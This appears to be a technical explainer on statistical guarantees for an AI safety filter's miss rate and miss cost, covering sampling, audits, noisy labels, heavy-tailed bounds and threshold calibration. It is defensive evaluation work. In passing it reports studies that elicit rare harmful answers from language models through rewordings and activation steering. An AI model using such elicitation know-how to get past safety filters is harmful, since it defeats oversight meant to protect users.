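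AI evaluations commonly handle groups of related questions with clustered standard errors, which Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. This method adds the correlation within each group to the usual error bar. If results within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation. The software library *evalci* (2026) gets a similar result by resampling whole groups instead of single questions. Neither method helps when the filter misses nothing, because their error bars then have zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that intervals based on the normal approximation fail on small tests even with clustered errors, and proposes a Bayesian model of the groups. Such a model needs prior assumptions about how miss rates vary between groups.

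Rewordings are less of a problem if the provider draws requests at random from a traffic log, because the draws are then independent even if the log contains thousands of versions of one attack. However, the bound covers only the traffic in that log.

### Sampling suspicious traffic more often

Live traffic contains requests that no test writer thought of, but only one in a thousand is harmful. The provider can find harmful ones faster by drawing suspicious requests more often and correcting for it afterwards, which is known as importance sampling. Suppose the log holds N requests and the provider makes m draws, choosing request i with probability pᵢ each time. If zᵢ is the cost of the miss on request i, or zero if there was none, the estimated miss cost per request is

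(1/m) · Σ zᵢ / (N · pᵢ), summed over the requests drawn.

Dividing by pᵢ removes the bias. On a single draw, request i contributes zᵢ/(N · pᵢ) with probability pᵢ, so its average contribution is zᵢ/N, which is its share of the true average. This works only if every request that could be a miss has some chance of being selected.

The factor 1/(N · pᵢ) is the request's weight, and a rare large weight can undo the benefit of uneven sampling. Suppose a separate risk score marks 1% of requests as suspicious, and 90% of the filter's extreme misses are among them. If the provider takes half of its sample from the suspicious group, each suspicious request has a weight of 0.02 and every other request has a weight of 1.98. A miss adds to the variance in proportion to its weight, so the variance from extreme misses falls to 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.98, or 22% of its level under plain random sampling. More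 than 90% of the remaining variance comes from the 10% of extreme misses that the score did not mark.

Now suppose the provider takes 99% of its sample from the suspicious group. The weight of every other request rises to 99, and the variance is about ten times as large as with plain sampling. Bounds that use the cost range also become looser, because the largest possible weighted cost is 99 million instead of 1 million.

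Pinterest uses this kind of sampling to measure the share of views that go to posts violating its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws posts in proportion to their views times a risk score. A small constant ensures that posts with very low scores can still be drawn. In production, using the score made the share of violating posts in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as it was when sampling by views alone.

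In a simulation in the same paper, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of labels. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unchanged score. Dobi and colleagues recommend the weakest emphasis on risk that yields enough violating posts.

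#### Choosing the most informative requests

There is a formula for the best sampling probabilities. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, derive the distribution that minimises the variance of a weighted estimate in large samples:

q*(x) ∝ P(x) · √E[ (loss − R)² | x ].

Here P(x) is the probability of request x in ordinary traffic, and R is the classifier's expected loss. If the filter passed a request that has probability p of being harmful and miss cost c, the square root is close to c · √p when R is comparatively small. A passed request with a 0.01% chance of being harmful and a miss cost of 1,000,000 should therefore be 100 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally common one with a 1% chance of being harmful and a miss cost of 1,000.

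The formula needs the true probability of harm, which is unknown, so Sawade and colleagues substitute the classifier's own estimate. They tested the method on a spam filter with an error rate of about 2.5%. With 70 labels, the method was about as accurate as random sampling with 200.

The method did worse than random sampling for a naive Bayes classifier, which made some of its mistakes with extreme confidence. It seldom selected those cases because the classifier rated them as safe. For a harmful-request filter, the misses that matter most are extreme requests that the filter confidently passes, which have a low chance of selection and a huge weight. A risk score from a separate model helps only if that model makes different mistakes.

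Sawade and colleagues also found that, in small samples, their confidence intervals contained the true value less often than stated, and that the intervals shrank to a single point when the sample contained no errors. *Active Testing* (2021) extends the approach by using the labels collected so far to guide which examples to label next. It keeps the selection random and uses weights to correct the bias, but a large weight can still make the estimate very inaccurate.

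### Auditing the requests that the filter passed

A provider that reviews only the requests its filter blocks, perhaps because they already look harmful, can find the filter's false alarms but not the harmful requests it let through. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in patients whose screening test was positive.

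*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of these have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the cancer rate in each group's biopsies holds for the whole group, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan detects only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

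This correction, due to Begg and Greenes, assumes that the biopsied patients represent those with the same scan result who were not biopsied. It is also unstable. The corrected figure is 77% if the 40 biopsies find two cancers instead of five, 87% if they find one, and 100% if they find none.

If nobody checks the passed requests, no correction is possible. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for searches that select documents for review, which have the same structure as a filter. The passed requests could all be harmless or all be harmful, and the labels on blocked requests would be identical in both cases. Any method that uses only those labels therefore gives the same answer in both cases. To be valid in the second case, it has to allow for the possibility that all passed requests are harmful.

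A random audit of passed requests solves this problem, but it needs many labels. If filter A blocks 1% of harmless requests, it passes about 989,000 requests a day, of which 47 are harmful, or about one in 21,000. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 100 harmful requests a day, the provider has to label about 30,000 passed requests and find no harmful ones, even though a sample of that size would contain one or two on average.

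A better search method can't remove the need for so many labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit needs a number of labels proportional to the number of passed requests divided by the number of misses it must rule out. In this example, an audit that succeeds at least half the time on a perfect filter needs about 4,500 labels on average. The result also covers importance sampling, because a valid audit has to work wherever the misses are, including among requests with low risk scores.

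The provider also needs to audit blocked requests to turn the number of misses into a miss rate, unless it already knows the prevalence. Filter A blocks about 10,900 requests a day, and 8.7% of them are harmful. Suppose the provider labels 1,000 blocked requests and finds 87 harmful ones, then labels 30,000 passed requests and finds one miss. With 97.5% confidence in each bound, the filter blocks at least about 770 harmful requests a day and misses at most about 184. Its miss rate is therefore at most 184/(184 + 770), or 19%, with 95% confidence, compared with a true rate of 4.7%.

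Such low rates also occur on social networks. Torabi (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks*, describes a large network where, after automated removals, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 remaining items may violate a policy. On many days the sample contains no violations, so the network reports an upper limit instead of an average.

A random audit gives almost no information about extreme misses, which filter A makes about once in 99 million passed requests. An audit of 30,000 requests that finds no misses can only bound the expected cost at nearly 100,000 per harmful request, about 90 times the cost of having no filter. The provider can use the audit to check the ordinary miss rate and find kinds of harm it overlooked, but it still needs the tier tests to get a useful bound on the expected cost.

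### Correcting labels that are sometimes wrong

The audit calculations assume perfect labels. If the labeller, a person or a language model, wrongly calls 1% of harmless requests harmful, an audit of 21,000 passed requests produces about 210 false misses for each true one. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest. If 0.1% of content violates a policy, a labeller with a 0.1% false-positive rate produces about as many false detections as true ones.

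If the labeller's error rates are known, a standard correction removes the bias. Let θ be the true harmful share, r the share of harmful requests that the labeller recognises, and f its false-positive rate. The labeller then reports a harmful share of rθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (reported share − f) / (r − f).

In practice, r and f come from a smaller set with trusted labels, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains for language models that grade other models' output. The correction assumes that the error rates in that set also apply to the requests under study. A labeller that recognises 90% of harmful requests in general may recognise a much smaller share of those the filter passed, because whatever misled the filter may also mislead the labeller.

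Even with correct assumptions, the estimate is too imprecise to be useful when misses are rare. With r = 90% and f = 1%, the labeller marks 1.004% of filter A's passed requests as harmful, and true misses account for only 0.004 percentage points of that. If the provider estimates f from 10,000 harmless requests, the standard error on f is about 0.1 percentage points. After the correction, the estimated number of misses has a standard error of about 1,100 a day, when the true number is 47.

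Published evaluations have had the same problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected error rates for one catalogue were negative because f was estimated from three labels. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, so the correction could not recover any of them.

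It is more reliable to have people check every passed request that the labeller reports as harmful. In a sample of 21,000, that means about 211 human reviews. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a similar design to find mentions of harm to pregnancies in police crash reports. A keyword search selects a small share of the reports, a model screens a random sample of the rest, and the study checks the model's positive answers. Human checks remove false misses, but they can't recover harmful requests that the labeller overlooked. The provider therefore has to divide its bound on confirmed misses by a lower limit on r. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a version of their audit for this case, but it requires that limit to be known.

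### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference offers another way to use cheap labels. A machine labels a large sample, people label a small random part of it, and the provider computes

estimate = human average + ω · (machine average on the whole sample − machine average on the human-labelled part).

Suppose human reviewers label 4% of the requests they check as harmful, while the machine's estimate is 5% for those same requests and 6% for the whole sample. The human-labelled part apparently contained fewer harmful requests than the whole, so with ω = 1 the method adds the one-point difference between the machine's estimates, which raises the human figure from 4% to 5%. If the machine's estimates tend to be too high, the bias affects both of them and cancels in the subtraction. The method therefore doesn't require knowing the machine's error rates,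 but the human-labelled part must be a random sample of the whole.

Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) extend prediction-powered inference to classifiers' true and false positive rates in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*. They show that with the best ω, the variance of the estimate in large samples is never higher than with the human labels alone. The size of the reduction depends on the quality of the machine labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that the method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of variation in the human labels that the machine labels explain.

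Researchers now apply the method widely in AI evaluation. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses it on about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, with the model GPT-5.2 as the judge. The judge agreed with people in 68% of cases. If people preferred each side equally often, that would correspond to an R² of about 0.13 and reduce the number of human labels needed by about 13%. The study therefore tries to select comparisons where the judge is likely to agree with people.

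*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) corrects for the machine labeller's errors separately in each group of examples. In simulations, this helped when the labeller's bias or noise differed between groups and made little difference otherwise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume the sampling plan is fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) is an exception. It uses e-values, a general form of the capital in the betting game above, and lets the provider improve the machine labeller and change which requests people label while the study is running.

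An alternative is to model the machine judge's errors explicitly. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a failure rate is below a limit α by checking whether the judge reports a rate below f + (r − f)α, where r is the share of true failures the judge flags and f is its false-positive rate. They lower this threshold to allow for uncertainty in r and f. In their experiments, prediction-powered methods usually certified acceptable models more often, but explicit error rates make it easier to see what is wrong with a judge. Feng and colleagues also derive when their test beats one that uses human labels alone. When failures are rare, the judge's false-positive rate must be lower than the failure rate, which is about one in 21,000 for filter A's passed requests.

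The standard forms of both approaches rely on normal approximations, and Feng and colleagues warn that theirs may be inaccurate when failures are rare. If the human-labelled part contains no misses, the error bar can be far too narrow, as it can be for the ordinary average.

By the rule of thumb, machine labels save far more human work on the requests a filter blocks than on those it passes. With a labeller at r = 90% and f = 1%, R² is about 0.79 among the requests that filter A blocks, 8.7% of which are harmful, so machine labels save nearly four-fifths of the human work. Among the requests that filter A passes, R² is about 0.004, and the saving is less than half a percent.

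## What can be guaranteed when a single miss could be catastrophic?

Every bound on expected cost so far relied on knowing C_max, the largest cost a miss can have. In the running example, C_max is 1,000,000 by assumption. A real provider that sets C_max claims to know the worst outcome of passing any single request, including requests unlike any it has seen. If it can't defend that figure, it needs another assumption or a different target.

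### Why the test data cannot replace the missing maximum

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no method can compute a useful confidence interval for a mean if it assumes only that the mean is finite. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) states that, as a consequence, without further restrictions no finite sample gives a nontrivial upper confidence bound on the mean of a nonnegative quantity, such as the cost of a filter's mistakes.

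Filter A has an expected cost of 12.43 per harmful request. Suppose a second filter behaves identically, except that once in 10 million harmful requests it also passes one that costs a trillion, which adds 100,000 to its expected cost. A test of 1,000 harmful requests has a 99.99% chance of not including such a request, in which case the two filters produce the same results. A method that usually gives a bound below 100,000 for filter A therefore usually does so for the second filter too, and that bound is false because the second filter's expected cost is above 100,000.

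If the rare miss becomes ten times rarer and a hundred times as costly, the expected cost rises about tenfold, and the test is even less likely to reveal the difference. Because this step can be repeated forever, a method that is valid at 95% confidence for every such distribution has to report an infinite bound at least 95% of the time, even for a filter that blocks everything. The provider could do equally well without a test by reporting an infinite bound at random 95% of the time and a bound of zero otherwise.

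A larger test doesn't help, because the miss can always be too rare for the test to detect. The theorem also covers procedures that decide after each observation whether to continue. Knowing that the costs have a maximum or a finite variance doesn't help either if the provider can't say how large it could be, because the second filter above has both.

The difficulty applies only to upper bounds. If the expected cost were 1, the probability that a random harmful request costs 1,000 or more would be at most one in a thousand, so a test with several such misses is evidence that the expected cost is higher. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that assume only non-negative data, and lists the bounds of Hoeffding, Bernstein, and Maurer and Pontil among those that need stronger assumptions. A provider without a C_max can therefore show that a filter's expected cost is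 high, but not that it is low.

Two common assumptions get around the theorem. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) assumes a known finite range, which is the assumption used so far. *Can we have it all?* (2025) instead restricts the quantity's moments, which are averages of its powers. The first moment is the mean, and the second is the average squared cost.

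### What a limit on the variance buys

Suppose the provider doesn't know C_max but knows that the variance of filter A's costs is at most V = 10 million, which is close to its true value. Chebyshev's inequality then puts the test average within √(V/(nδ)) of the expected cost with probability at least 1 − δ. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) explains that this is essentially the best possible bound for the ordinary average. The margin grows quickly as δ shrinks, because a single catastrophic observation can move the average far from the expected cost.

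The median-of-means estimator limits that damage. The provider divides the test results at random into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average has at least a 75% chance of being within two of its own standard deviations of the expected cost. The median can be further away only if at least half of the blocks are, which has a probability of at most e^(−k/8). With k = 8 · ln(1/δ), the margin is

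√( 32 · V · ln(1/δ) / n ).

For 95% confidence, that means 24 blocks.

Catoni's estimator gets a smaller margin by replacing the ordinary average. The average is the value y at which the differences between the observations and y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator applies a function that grows only logarithmically to each difference before adding them, so a very large cost raises the result much less than it raises the average. The margin of the resulting upper bound is √( 2V · ln(1/δ) / (n − 2 ln(1/δ)) ). This is nearly the square-root term of Bernstein's inequality, without the term that contained C_max.

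| Method, with the variance known | Harmful requests for a margin of 10, 95% confidence | The same, 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average with Chebyshev | 2 million | 1 billion |
| Median-of-means | 9.6 million | 30 million |
| Catoni | 600,000 | 1.8 million |

Median-of-means is worse than Chebyshev at 95% confidence because its constant is large, and it becomes better only above about 99.4% confidence. Catoni's estimator needs about as many harmful requests as the Gaffke bound needed with a known C_max.

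Both estimators are dangerous if the provider reports them without their margins. In a test of 1,000 harmful requests, one extreme miss affects only one of the 24 blocks, so the median doesn't reflect it. The estimate for filter A is then about 0.5, when the true figure is 12.43. Only the margin, about 980, protects against this underestimate.

#### Could anyone know the variance of harm from misuse?

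Lugosi and Mendelson say that assuming a known variance is generally unrealistic. An upper limit on the variance also works, but the margin then depends on that limit. *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) notes that the tuning parameter of Catoni's estimator is hard to choose when the variance is unknown, and studies a version that is rescaled using the data. By Bahadur and Savage's theorem, this version cannot give a guaranteed upper bound without some other restriction.

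A limit on the variance of a filter's costs implies a limit on the cost of every possible miss, however rare. If the average squared cost is at most 10 million, a miss that occurs once in a billion harmful requests can cost at most 100 million, the same as a hundred extreme misses. The example's service would see such a miss about once in 2,700 years, so no log of past traffic can confirm what it would cost.

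Banks can sometimes justify limits like this, because a fraudulent payment can't exceed the card's limit. Misuse of an AI system has no such limit, and the worst cases are ones that haven't happened. The provider could set C_max at, say, a trillion, on the grounds that no request can do more harm than destroying everything of value. That is a real maximum, but the zero-miss formula would then require 300 billion harmful requests, or about 820,000 years of traffic, to bring the bound down to 10.

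#### Other moments

Median-of-means still works when the variance may be infinite, provided there is a limit on a lower moment, the average of |cost − mean|^(1 + a) for some a between 0 and 1. The margin then shrinks in proportion to n^(−a/(1 + a)). For a = 0.5, halving the margin takes eight times as many examples, instead of the four times needed when the variance is finite. Lugosi and Mendelson prove a matching lower bound on the margin, so no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

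Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove bounds on expected cost that hold for every classifier in a class at once, if the cost has a finite moment of some order above 1. The expected cost is the area under the curve that plots the probability of a cost above t against t. They bound the gap between this curve and the sample's version relative to the probability, so the allowed gap is small where large costs are rare. Where t is too large for the sample to be informative, they use the moment to limit the remaining area. Vapnik had published one-sided versions earlier, but Cortes and colleagues judge his proofs incorrect and supply new ones.

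In the version for the second moment, the margin is

√E[Z²] · ε · ( ½ + √(1 + ½ · ln(1/ε)) ),

where Z is again the cost of the filter's decision on a harmful request, and ε shrinks roughly as 1/√n and grows with the variety of the class. For filter A alone, a margin of 10 requires roughly 17 million harmful requests. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) improves on these results but still assumes a finite moment.

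The formula uses the true moment, which the provider doesn't know. Cortes and colleagues also prove an inequality that uses only the sample's moment, but it limits how far the test average can lie above the expected cost, while a provider needs to know how far it can lie below.

### Capping the cost

The provider can instead choose a cap K and split the expected cost into two parts:

E[Z] = E[ min(Z, K) ] + E[ excess of Z over K ].

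The first part has a known range, so all the earlier bounds apply to it. With a cap of 1,000 and a known variance for the capped costs, Bernstein's inequality gives a margin of 1 for filter A after about 14,000 harmful requests, or two weeks of traffic. But the capped cost is lower for filter B (1.22) than for filter A (2.44), even though B is more harmful, because the cap removes an excess of 49.95 for B and only 9.99 for A.

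A limit on the second moment would also limit the expected excess over the cap K, to at most E[Z²]/(4K). With a second moment of 10 million and a cap of 1,000,000, the excess could add at most 2.5 to the expected cost. Without such a limit, the provider can report bounds on both the expected capped cost and how often a miss costs more than the cap. The second bound is on an ordinary miss rate and needs no maximum cost, but a miss just above the cap counts the same as a catastrophe.

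### Quantiles and the average of the worst cases

Snell, Zollo and colleagues argue in *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) that the expected loss alone is not enough when the distribution of errors matters, so they bound quantiles of the loss. The 99% quantile, also called the value at risk, is the smallest value that the loss does not exceed for at least 99% of harmful requests.

The ranking of the test results gives an upper bound on a quantile of the cost, without assuming any limit on the costs. Each result has at least a 1% chance of reaching the 99% quantile, so 299 harmful requests, the same number as for a 1% miss rate, are enough for 95% confidence that at least one result reaches it. The largest cost in the test is therefore an upper bound on that quantile, with 95% confidence. This doesn't contradict Bahadur and Savage, because a miss that occurs once in 10 million requests hardly changes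 the quantile, however large its cost.

For the same reason, a quantile can hide the misses that matter most.

| Cost per harmful request | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0 |
| 99% quantile | 10 | 10 |
| 99.9% quantile | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% quantile | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1,206 | 5,108 |
| Expected cost | 12.43 | 51.17 |

The filters differ only at higher quantiles. The 99.998% quantile is 1,000 for A and 1,000,000 for B, but showing that A's is no higher than 1,000 takes about 150,000 harmful requests without an extreme miss. Filter A would pass that test only about 22% of the time.

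The average of the worst 1% is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at the 99% level. It ranks the filters correctly because it includes the extreme misses at their full cost. But CVaR is never lower than the expected cost, so any upper bound on CVaR is also an upper bound on the expected cost. No such bound exists without assumptions, so the provider again needs a maximum cost or a bound on a moment of the cost distribution.

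An intermediate measure averages the costs between two quantiles, for example from 99% to 99.9%. It doesn't require a maximum cost, but it leaves out the worst 0.1% in this example. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) defines a general family that covers all these measures by averaging quantiles with user-chosen weights, and uses it to assess prompts for language models. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also applies tail measures to language models. According to *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), an earlier method that first bounds the whole distribution of losses tends to overestimate the risk, so a provider using it may block more requests than the target requires.

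### The chance of any extreme miss during a deployment

If one extreme miss is unacceptable, the provider may care less about averages than about whether such a miss will happen at all. Write q for the probability that a random request is an extreme one that the filter passes. Over N independent requests, the chance of at least one extreme miss is

1 − (1 − q)^N, or about 1 − e^(−Nq).

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and produces a harmful output with probability one in a million. The model averages one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

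Filter A passes, on average, one extreme request per 100 million requests. The chance that it passes at least one is 1% in a day, 26% in 30 days and 97% in a year. Filter B is practically certain to pass at least one in a year.

Suppose the provider wants the yearly chance of an extreme miss to be at most 5%. With 365 million requests a year, q can be at most 1.4 in 10 billion, about 71 times lower than filter A's rate. To show this with 95% confidence by random testing, the provider needs about 21 billion requests without an extreme miss, or 58 years of traffic. At any traffic volume, a test without failures has to be ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or about 58, times as long as the deployment it covers. Even if the provider accepted a 50% chance of an extreme miss, the test would have to be 4.3 times as long as the deployment.

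Testing the extreme tier separately reduces the total number of requests the provider needs to test, but not the number of extreme ones. The service receives about 365 extreme requests a year, so the filter may miss at most one in about 7,100 of them. To show that the filter meets this limit, the provider needs about 21,000 independent extreme requests, all blocked, and must also know how common such requests are. Collecting 21,000 from traffic at one a day would still take 58 years.

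This target avoids the dispute over C_max because the provider only has to decide which misses count as extreme. It leaves out how much harm each extreme miss does and what the other tiers contribute. The formula also assumes that requests are independent draws from the tested distribution, and that assumption fails when attackers search for a prompt that works.

### Forecasting from the observed tail

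Since direct testing takes so long, some researchers extrapolate from near-failures instead. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how often a language model will produce harmful answers in a deployment much larger than the test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question, rather than recording one success or failure per query. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 therefore still contributes information.

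The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, once scores are high enough. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. From a test of 1,000 queries, for example, they can estimate the elicitation probability that only one query in 100,000 exceeds. They then combine the forecast tail with the observed scores to estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer over n queries, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

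They tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Forecasts from 900 test queries of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes and models, that share was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores. For the chance of at least one harmful answer, forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

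Errors of that size matter for a yearly target. If a provider forecast a 5% chance of an extreme miss in a year, and the true rate of such misses was ten times the forecast, the yearly chance would be 40%. The forecasts also have no confidence levels. Each is based on ten scores, so Jones and colleagues warn that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

Most of the study's experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or a keyword within it, because this takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the keyword. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. No deployment in the study was more than 1,000 times larger than its test. The researchers expect the method to extend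 to billions of queries but have no data at that scale. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

#### Later work on rare failures

Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probabilities with importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model whose internal activations they have altered to make it less safe. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automated judge of harm.

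Their results show that one answer per query is a poor test. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful queries once, using its most likely wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Harmless-looking changes to a query's wording shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case on unseen queries and report a close match. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 queries at random, using 30% for the test and 70% for the simulated deployment, so rewordings of the same query would usually appear in both sets. The deployment was also little more than twice the size of the test. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about new kinds of request or much larger deployments.

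Searching directly for the rare inputs can instead fail by finding none of them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that importance sampling over inputs had a lower average error than extrapolation on small models. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, such a search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero.

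*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) aims to make the forecasts more reliable by training an AI agent so that its results on a few tasks predict its worst result on many. According to the paper, ordinary safety training may not achieve this. If it lowers every risk score by the same factor, the shape of the tail stays the same, and a forecast can still be too low.

None of these studies tested a filter. A provider could apply the same idea to the filter's scores on extreme requests, extending the trend from requests it narrowly blocked to requests it would pass. That works only if the catastrophic misses follow the same trend. An extreme request in an unfamiliar language or code may get a very low score for reasons that none of the tested requests share. As in the Bahadur–Savage argument, the test results would look the same whether or not such requests exist. A high forecast is still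 a good reason to delay a release, but a low forecast doesn't remove the need to test the 21 billion requests.

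## Does the guarantee survive choosing the threshold or prompt on the same data?

The test-set bounds above hold only for a filter fixed in advance, but most providers also use their labelled data to choose settings such as the blocking threshold or the wording of the prompt. Several methods extend the guarantee to settings chosen this way, but they differ in what the provider may choose and in what the stated confidence means.

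### Why the best of many candidates looks too good

Suppose a provider writes 20 prompts, and each produces a filter with a true miss rate just above 1%. The provider tests every filter on 299 harmful requests. Each filter has a 5% chance of blocking all 299, in which case the provider wrongly concludes that its miss rate is at most 1%. If the provider draws a separate random sample for each filter, the chance that at least one of the 20 blocks every request is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the provider will pick that one. If the provider tests all the filters on the same sample, the chance depends on how much their misses overlap, and it stays at 5% only if they all miss the same requests.

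The Bonferroni correction fixes this by computing each of K bounds with an error probability of δ/K instead of δ, just as the tier tests divided δ among three bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K bounds then hold, including the one for whichever filter the provider picks. This is true however the results are related.

The correction requires relatively few extra examples because the sample size depends on δ only through its logarithm. To show a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, a single filter must block 299 harmful requests without a miss, a filter chosen from 20 must block 597, and one chosen from 1,000 must block 986.

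The provider could instead choose the filter on one half of the data and test it on the other. That requires no correction, but if the chosen filter fails its test, the provider needs new data before it can try another. With Bonferroni, it can switch to any other candidate whose bound is low enough. But Bonferroni requires the list of candidates to be complete before the provider looks at the data. If the provider rewrites a prompt after reading the requests that prompt missed, there is no fixed K to divide by.

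### Choosing a threshold

Many filters give each request a score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but lowering the threshold never increases the number of misses, and this ordering makes the Bonferroni correction unnecessary.

Neyman–Pearson classification limits the more serious kind of error and minimises the other. For a filter, this means causing as few false alarms as possible while keeping the miss rate at or below a limit α. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a procedure that works with any scoring model. Applied to a filter, it has four steps:

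1. Train the scoring model, keeping n harmful requests out of the training data.
2. Score those n requests and sort them from the highest score to the lowest.
3. For each rank k, compute v(k), an upper limit on the probability that a threshold at the k-th highest score has a true miss rate above α.
4. Set the threshold at the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ.

The formula for step 3 is

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

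where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j requests out of n. This is the probability that a filter with a miss rate of exactly α would block at least k of the n requests.

With 1,000 held-out requests, a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, the smallest valid k is 962, so the chosen threshold misses 38 requests. Tong and colleagues tested the alternative of allowing misses on 5% of the sample, which would be 50 here. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, only about half of the resulting classifiers kept their true error rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

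The procedure needs no correction for the many thresholds it considers. The true miss rate equals α at one particular threshold, and the procedure fails only if it picks a higher one. This happens only if the sample contains unusually few harmful requests scoring below that particular threshold, and the probability of such a sample is the same whichever threshold the provider ends up with.

The minimum sample follows from the case k = n, where the filter blocks every held-out harmful request. It is 59 for a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, and 299 for a limit of 1%. These numbers can be hard to reach when the events are rare. For example, Tong and colleagues predicted the onset of state-led mass killings from 6,365 observations, only 60 of which preceded an onset, and they used half of those 60 to set the threshold. They suggest that a limit of 20% on missed onsets, at 90% confidence, might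 be reasonable for users who accept an error rate of up to 40% on the other cases.

#### From miss counts to miss costs

Neyman–Pearson classification gives every miss the same weight. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to any loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. A prediction set is a list of possible labels, and a more cautious system makes the list longer. Lowering a filter's threshold makes it more cautious and never adds a miss, so the cost of its misses meets the same condition.

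The provider computes an upper bound on the expected miss cost at each threshold, at the full confidence level. It starts with the threshold so low that the filter blocks everything, and raises it until the next step would put the bound above the target. The threshold where it stops meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ, for the same reason as before.

The method works with any bound that is valid for one fixed threshold, so the provider can use the separate tier tests described earlier. If it set a target of 24 in advance, it could also choose the threshold on the 2,203 requests that gave a bound of 23.7, without needing a larger sample. The scoring model's training data may come from a different distribution, as Bates and colleagues note, but the calibration set must match the traffic.

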